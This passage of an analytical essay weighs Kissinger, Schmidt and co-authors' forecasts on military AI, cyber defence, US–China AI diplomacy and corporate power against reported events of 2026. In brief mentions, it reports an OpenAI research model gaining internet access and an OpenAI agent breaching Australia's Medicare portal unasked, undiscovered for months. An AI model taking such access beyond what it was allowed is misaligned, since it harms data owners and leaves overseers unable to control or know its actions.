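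Supporters can reply that states need only a rough warning, that spies can supply much of it, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. This is a reasonable answer about detecting buildings, but a weaker one about knowing what happens inside them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had dominated recent progress. Outsiders had therefore misjudged even a company that publishes a lot, and a strike on a data centre would not destroy an algorithm that its owners had copied elsewhere.

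The proposal also carries a risk described in "The Age of AI" in 2021. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's warning that some AI defences might be so responsive that adversaries would attack "before the systems are operational". Preventive sabotage makes such attacks more likely, unless the threat alone is enough to deter rivals.

What the laboratories did in 2026 fits the essay badly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Both companies acted without waiting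 for a binding promise from their rivals, and both told the public what they were doing instead of keeping it secret.

But the pauses were small. OpenAI's lasted less than two weeks, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can accept a delay that small without trusting anyone. The essay was also mostly about states, not companies, and a state that had slowed down or sped up a secret programme would not have announced it.

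This forecast has partly come true. Outsiders do struggle to measure progress, but leading developers have sometimes publicly put safety ahead of speed. There is no good public evidence that states have sabotaged each other's AI projects, although successful sabotage of the kind the essay describes would leave little evidence.

### Exact weapons and the school in Minab

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie wrote that AI-enabled weapons "will be unprecedentedly exact". They reasoned that armies have always lacked knowledge of the enemy's location, that science has steadily made weapons more accurate, and that AI will continue the trend. AI would therefore "shrink the gap between original intent and ultimate outcome", including when the intent is to kill.

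This treats two kinds of accuracy as one. Engineers can measure how close a missile lands to its aim point. Whether that point was the right target depends on intelligence, so a missile can land exactly where it was aimed and still hit the wrong place.

The Iran war of 2026 tested the second kind on a large scale. Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon gave it long-term status in March, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, or roughly 42 an hour.

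One of them was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No published account suggests that the missiles missed. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the system.

A Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, listed old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes of the school strike. Erfan (2026) relayed these findings in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes well beyond the findings, which list AI as one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,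 Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

It is still not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed a list that people had drawn up, or what the officers who approved the strike saw. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as designed on outdated data. In that case, the fault lies with whoever trusted the result.

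US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, responded by tightening its procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating adds that Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This might well help, because a program can compare a target list with recent images faster than an analyst can.

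Checking the forecast requires an error rate, which can't be worked out from one terrible error. Even a lower rate can mean more mistakes if AI also increases the number of strikes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day hits ten wrong places. If AI halves that rate but lets the same force strike four times as many targets, it hits twenty. Keating cites reporting that Lavender, in Gaza, was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

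Evidence from before the Iran war does not support the forecast either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the introduction of AI into American targeting in Somalia. She found that civilian harm had risen and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a correlation, and changes in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them could also explain the increase.

The forecast has no date, and it is too early to judge. Its supporters would have to show that a smaller share of strikes now hit the wrong people, but the evidence so far suggests the opposite.

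### Data centres as targets

The essay predicts that people "may not even be the primary targets" in future wars once machines do the fighting, and that data centres could provoke an attack where territory would not. It says surrender "will come" when a country can no longer protect its technology, whatever is left of its army. The reasoning is that an AI-enabled force depends on its computers as an older army depended on its soldiers, so an enemy gains most by destroying the computers.

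Data centres are tempting targets because they are large, expensive and impossible to move, and weapons that can reach them have become cheap. Milley and Schmidt put the cost of Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 at no more than $100 million, while the Israeli and American defence cost over $2 billion. Schmidt's later proposal with Hendrycks and Wang explicitly includes strikes on data centres.

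In 2026 there were reports of strikes on cloud-computing sites in the Gulf. If they are accurate, they only loosely support the first half of the forecast. Cloud sites serve banks, shops and government offices as well as AI, so an attacker might strike one for the same reasons it would attack a port or a refinery. Confirming the authors' reasoning would require evidence that the attacker wanted to weaken an enemy's AI.

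The other half of the forecast has fared badly. Ukraine is the best test, since both sides there have used drones and robots on a huge scale. Drone operators use AI to avoid obstacles and find targets, and ground robots evacuate the wounded and clear explosives. Milley and Schmidt estimated that ten drones costing $500 each could immobilise a Russian tank worth $10 million, 2,000 times the cost of the drones. Schmidt disclosed in the same essay that he had long invested in defence technology. Yet the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Drone operators are safer because they work from a distance, but anyone in view of a drone's camera is in much more danger.

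Schmidt had conceded much of this before *Genesis* came out. In the autumn of 2024, he and Milley wrote that civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine "cast doubt" on the idea that wars were becoming less deadly. His essay with Kissinger and Mundie, two months later, omits this caution. The deaths in Minab are further evidence against the idea.

If the Gulf reports are accurate, the forecast is partly correct, since data centres have come under attack but people have remained the main victims. Its defenders can say that it was about a later kind of war, between machines, and it is too early to judge that part.

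### Cyber attack and defence

Attackers have long had the advantage in cyberspace because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix all of them. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie thought that AI could speed up the response enough to "allow cyber defenses to match cyber offenses". At the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt argued that an AI could attack continuously until something worked and that only another AI could keep up with it, so defence might mean letting AI fight AI. He also wanted a way to disconnect vital systems from the internet, which suggests he had limited confidence in such a defence.

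After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to write a correction, known as a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. The attacker can skip most of these steps. Suppose AI cuts the time both sides need to find a flaw from 60 days to two, but owners still take 30 days to test and install the patch. If both sides start looking on the same day, the defender's total time falls from 90 days to 32, but the defender still finishes 30 days after the attacker. One lasting advantage for defenders is that they can search their own software for flaws before they release it.

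Events in 2026 suggest that installing patches is now the bottleneck. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), described organisations racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and noted that hurried patches can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. So AI is helping defenders find weaknesses on a large scale, as Kissinger, Schmidt and their co-authors hoped, but the people who maintain the machines are struggling to keep up.

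AI is also breaking into systems, sometimes without being asked to. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. Defence is not matching attack when the victim takes three months to learn of a breach, however good the software is.

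The forecast is too vague to judge, because Kissinger and his co-authors did not say what would show that defence had caught up. A usable test would compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly found flaw with how long it takes to patch most affected machines. If patching were faster for several years running, the forecast would have been right.

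## Forecasts about diplomacy, US–China rivalry and world order

### A plan for AI arms control

The authors wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss limits on military AI before a disaster forced them to. In the 2021 lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt pointed out that American strategists had worked out the doctrines of nuclear restraint only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kissinger recalled seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech where academics had developed the ideas behind arms control, and said that nothing like them existed for AI. He also saw a drawback to such talks, since a government that warned a rival about a danger might teach it a technique it had not thought of.

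Kissinger made the proposal specific in October 2023 with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who studies conflict between great powers. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco that November. American and Chinese scientists would advise both leaders. In the United States, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, such as testing new models for extreme risks before release. Eventually, countries would set up an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

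They expected AI to be harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and competing companies give too little weight to national interests. AI is also harder to count than warheads, as *The Age of AI* had noted, because it develops in laboratories and in people's minds. Nuclear arms control took decades, and AI is spreading too fast for such long negotiations.

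An agency like the IAEA will struggle to monitor AI if AI can't be counted. The IAEA can monitor nuclear programmes because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI, but counting processors does not reveal what their owners trained on them. Kissinger and Allison also dismissed calls for a pause or a world regulator, arguing that leading states would have to subordinate their sovereignty. Rival states would also have to give up some sovereignty to allow inspectors real access to their laboratories.

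### The record of the talks

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two days later Schmidt and Allison went further and called for an international ban on weapons that make their own decisions, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

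The official talks then lapsed. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to meet in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that this would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025.

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy institute, gave hacking as one reason to restart official talks. It argued that American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. It conceded that skeptics of such talks included former American officials. After the visit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi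 Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* observed that Washington had issued no similar statement.

Trump was still reluctant in September. On the day of Xi's visit to Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, the governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

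An incident channel could prevent a war if it works. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake and Beijing takes it for an attack. The company has to notice what its agent did and tell the American government, which has to tell Beijing, and Beijing has to believe it. OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which the Australian government learned of three months late, shows how the early steps can fail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

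Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", which expresses a wish and also covers civilian AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Only the US side has described the understanding on military AI, and it did so in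 an interview, so the understanding is much weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

None of this counts as a successful forecast, because Kissinger and Allison recommended that Biden and Xi meet but did not predict that they would. Their advice may not even have influenced the meeting, since they treated the APEC gathering as a ready-made opportunity and Biden and Xi could well have met there anyway.

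Their other recommendations have fared worse. The White House has negotiated voluntary promises with AI companies, but no bipartisan commission is drafting mandatory safeguards, and no inspection agency exists. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators deleted every mention of AI from the draft document of the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The closest equivalent to Kissinger's old seminars is a conference that Shaw, Herzog and Potter helped organise in California in April 2026. It brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies, and a second is due in April 2027.

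The essay makes one real forecast, that AI would move too fast for lengthy negotiations, and so far it has been borne out. The agreement on an incident channel came two years and ten months after the promise of talks in 2023. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How far behind China is

Schmidt has described China's position in several ways. In the 2021 lecture he called China "a peer", but added that his National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had found the United States "still slightly ahead". In May 2024 he told CNBC that the United States led by two or three years. That November, at Harvard, he and Allison called the two countries "close" and said that China was catching up despite American limits on chips. In August 2025 he and the researcher Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that China was putting AI to use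 while American companies pursued AGI. In January 2026 he warned at Davos that Europe would end up using Chinese models unless it paid for its own.

"Peer" and "close" have no threshold, so only the direction can be checked. Schmidt expected China to gain ground.

He also thought that small gaps could matter a great deal. At Harvard he said that a lead of a few months "can get amplified by the change in slope", as quoted by Russia Matters. Suppose AI doubles the speed of an American laboratory's research when it is six months ahead of a Chinese rival. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the Americans have made what used to be a year's progress, so the gap in ability has doubled. But the rival then speeds up too and covers that ground in six months, so it is still only six months behind. The lead could become permanent only if the Americans had an advantage the Chinese could not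 copy, such as far more computing power, or used those months to stop them.

By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone could download, were some months behind the best American models on sale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba says its new Qwen4-Max, which it has not released for download, rivals the leading American models. These comparisons probably understate the American lead, because the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Even so, a gap of months is much smaller than the two or three years Schmidt estimated in 2024.

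China is much further behind in computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips use more energy for the same work.

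Developers can build nearly equal models with much less hardware in several ways. Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs, and a follower can avoid experiments the leader has already shown to be useless. Chinese companies can also rent processors in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals. If rented computing explains much of China's progress, the gap between US and Chinese models should widen in 2027.

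Washington still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to build its own chips, and that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He was defending his government's policy, so his estimate is not neutral. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But answering users' requests is easier on weak chips than training a new model.

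On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) explains that technology already public through open-source releases is exempt and that open-source exports would get simpler licences. Beijing thus wants some control over which AI technologies leave the country while letting its open models spread.

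Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, even in the United States. In a report, the Republican chairs of two House committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies that use them. The models are cheap and easy to adapt, and they work well, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs call using the models a security risk and say that removing them later would take years. Chinese state media also publicize partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, that China announced in July, Asia Times (2026) reported.

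Schmidt expected China to catch up, and it partly has. The gap in models has narrowed and Chinese models have gained customers abroad, but the hardware gap remains large.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021, Kissinger made a related forecast that no country would tolerate another's monopoly in a major technology. China has behaved as he predicted, at great expense. Most other countries have neither a leading model nor an advanced chip industry, and they buy American technology, download Chinese models, or do both. This forecast is also partly borne out, because it holds for a great power but not for every country.

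### Training costs and the number of models

In their 2023 essay in The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected AI to concentrate power. They put the cost of training the biggest models at "north of $1 billion per model". They reasoned that few organisations could afford this, so there might be relatively few very large models in the next decade, and their design and control "will be highly concentrated". They thought power might begin to spread later, as older models became cheaper.

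The essay's cost figure was far too high. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated the computing for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the most expensive models of 2023, at less than $200 million each. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of buying GPT-4's hardware outright, which is closer to the essay's figure. But the same processors can train many models, so attributing the whole purchase to one model is misleading.

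| Model | Estimated cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $78 million | Computing for training |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | $191 million | Computing for training |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About $800 million | Buying the hardware outright |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $5.6 million | Renting processors for the final training run |

Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice it manages perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 70 million processor-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add a lot to this. Still, by this rough estimate, the final training of many leading models in 2026 seems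 to have cost less than the essay claimed for 2023.

The conclusion has held up better than the premise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and only a handful of other companies come close. The cost of the whole enterprise keeps newcomers out more than the price of one model does. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

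The essay predicted that power would spread as old models became cheap, but Chinese companies have been giving away new ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

Running such a model still takes money. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which fill 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least seven. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal gang can rent that many, but few individuals would. The forecast that design and control would be concentrated has partly come true, since few organisations can design a leading model but thousands can control a copy of one that is nearly as good.

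### Companies, gangs and states

*Genesis* goes further on the question of power. In their Foreign Affairs essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagine AI companies gaining "totalizing" economic, military and political power and forming alliances that take over the functions of states. Alternatively, uncontrolled open-source AI might let "smaller gangs or tribes" govern, supply and defend themselves, and religion might matter more than citizenship. These scenarios are offered only as possibilities and are too vague to judge, but the events of 2026 bear on how plausible they are.

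Open models give small groups new abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot had lowered the score from 90.5 per cent by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. A gang with this model could probably do more damage than it could have a year earlier. But governing a community also takes land, food, money and some way to settle disputes, and no gang or religious community is known to have used AI to replace a state.

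The strongest argument that states are losing control starts with the information companies can withhold from them. Companies build the most capable models, keep some private and decide which incidents to report. Shaw and colleagues write that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. They add that the companies and governments backing their conference recognise that state primacy over such technologies "has diminished". Governments also depend on these companies, as the Pentagon does on Palantir for choosing targets. And once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy.

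Companies have begun to negotiate rules among themselves. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested and offered to collaborate. Governments normally decide how powerful a technology may become, and these exchanges look like an early version of the alliances that *Genesis* describes.

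The same episode also supplies the best argument on the other side, which is that companies need the state's permission to talk to one another and so have not replaced it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for an exemption from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

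States can also decide what the companies may sell. Washington limits which chips Nvidia may export to China, one of the world's largest markets. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission was reportedly planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December.

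American states have gone further than the federal government. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours and fine developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

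The federal government has relied on promises from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord can support either argument. Trump got six of the most powerful companies in the world to accept a deadline, but the commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay their own auditors unless later rules change this.

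On balance, the case that states remain in charge is stronger for now. Governments can block sales, cut off chips and take companies to court, and no AI company has openly defied a major government over its models and won. Governments' weakness is that they can't restrict a model they don't know about. Reporting rules and audits address this, but most have not yet taken effect, and none covers a copy of a Chinese model running on rented processors.
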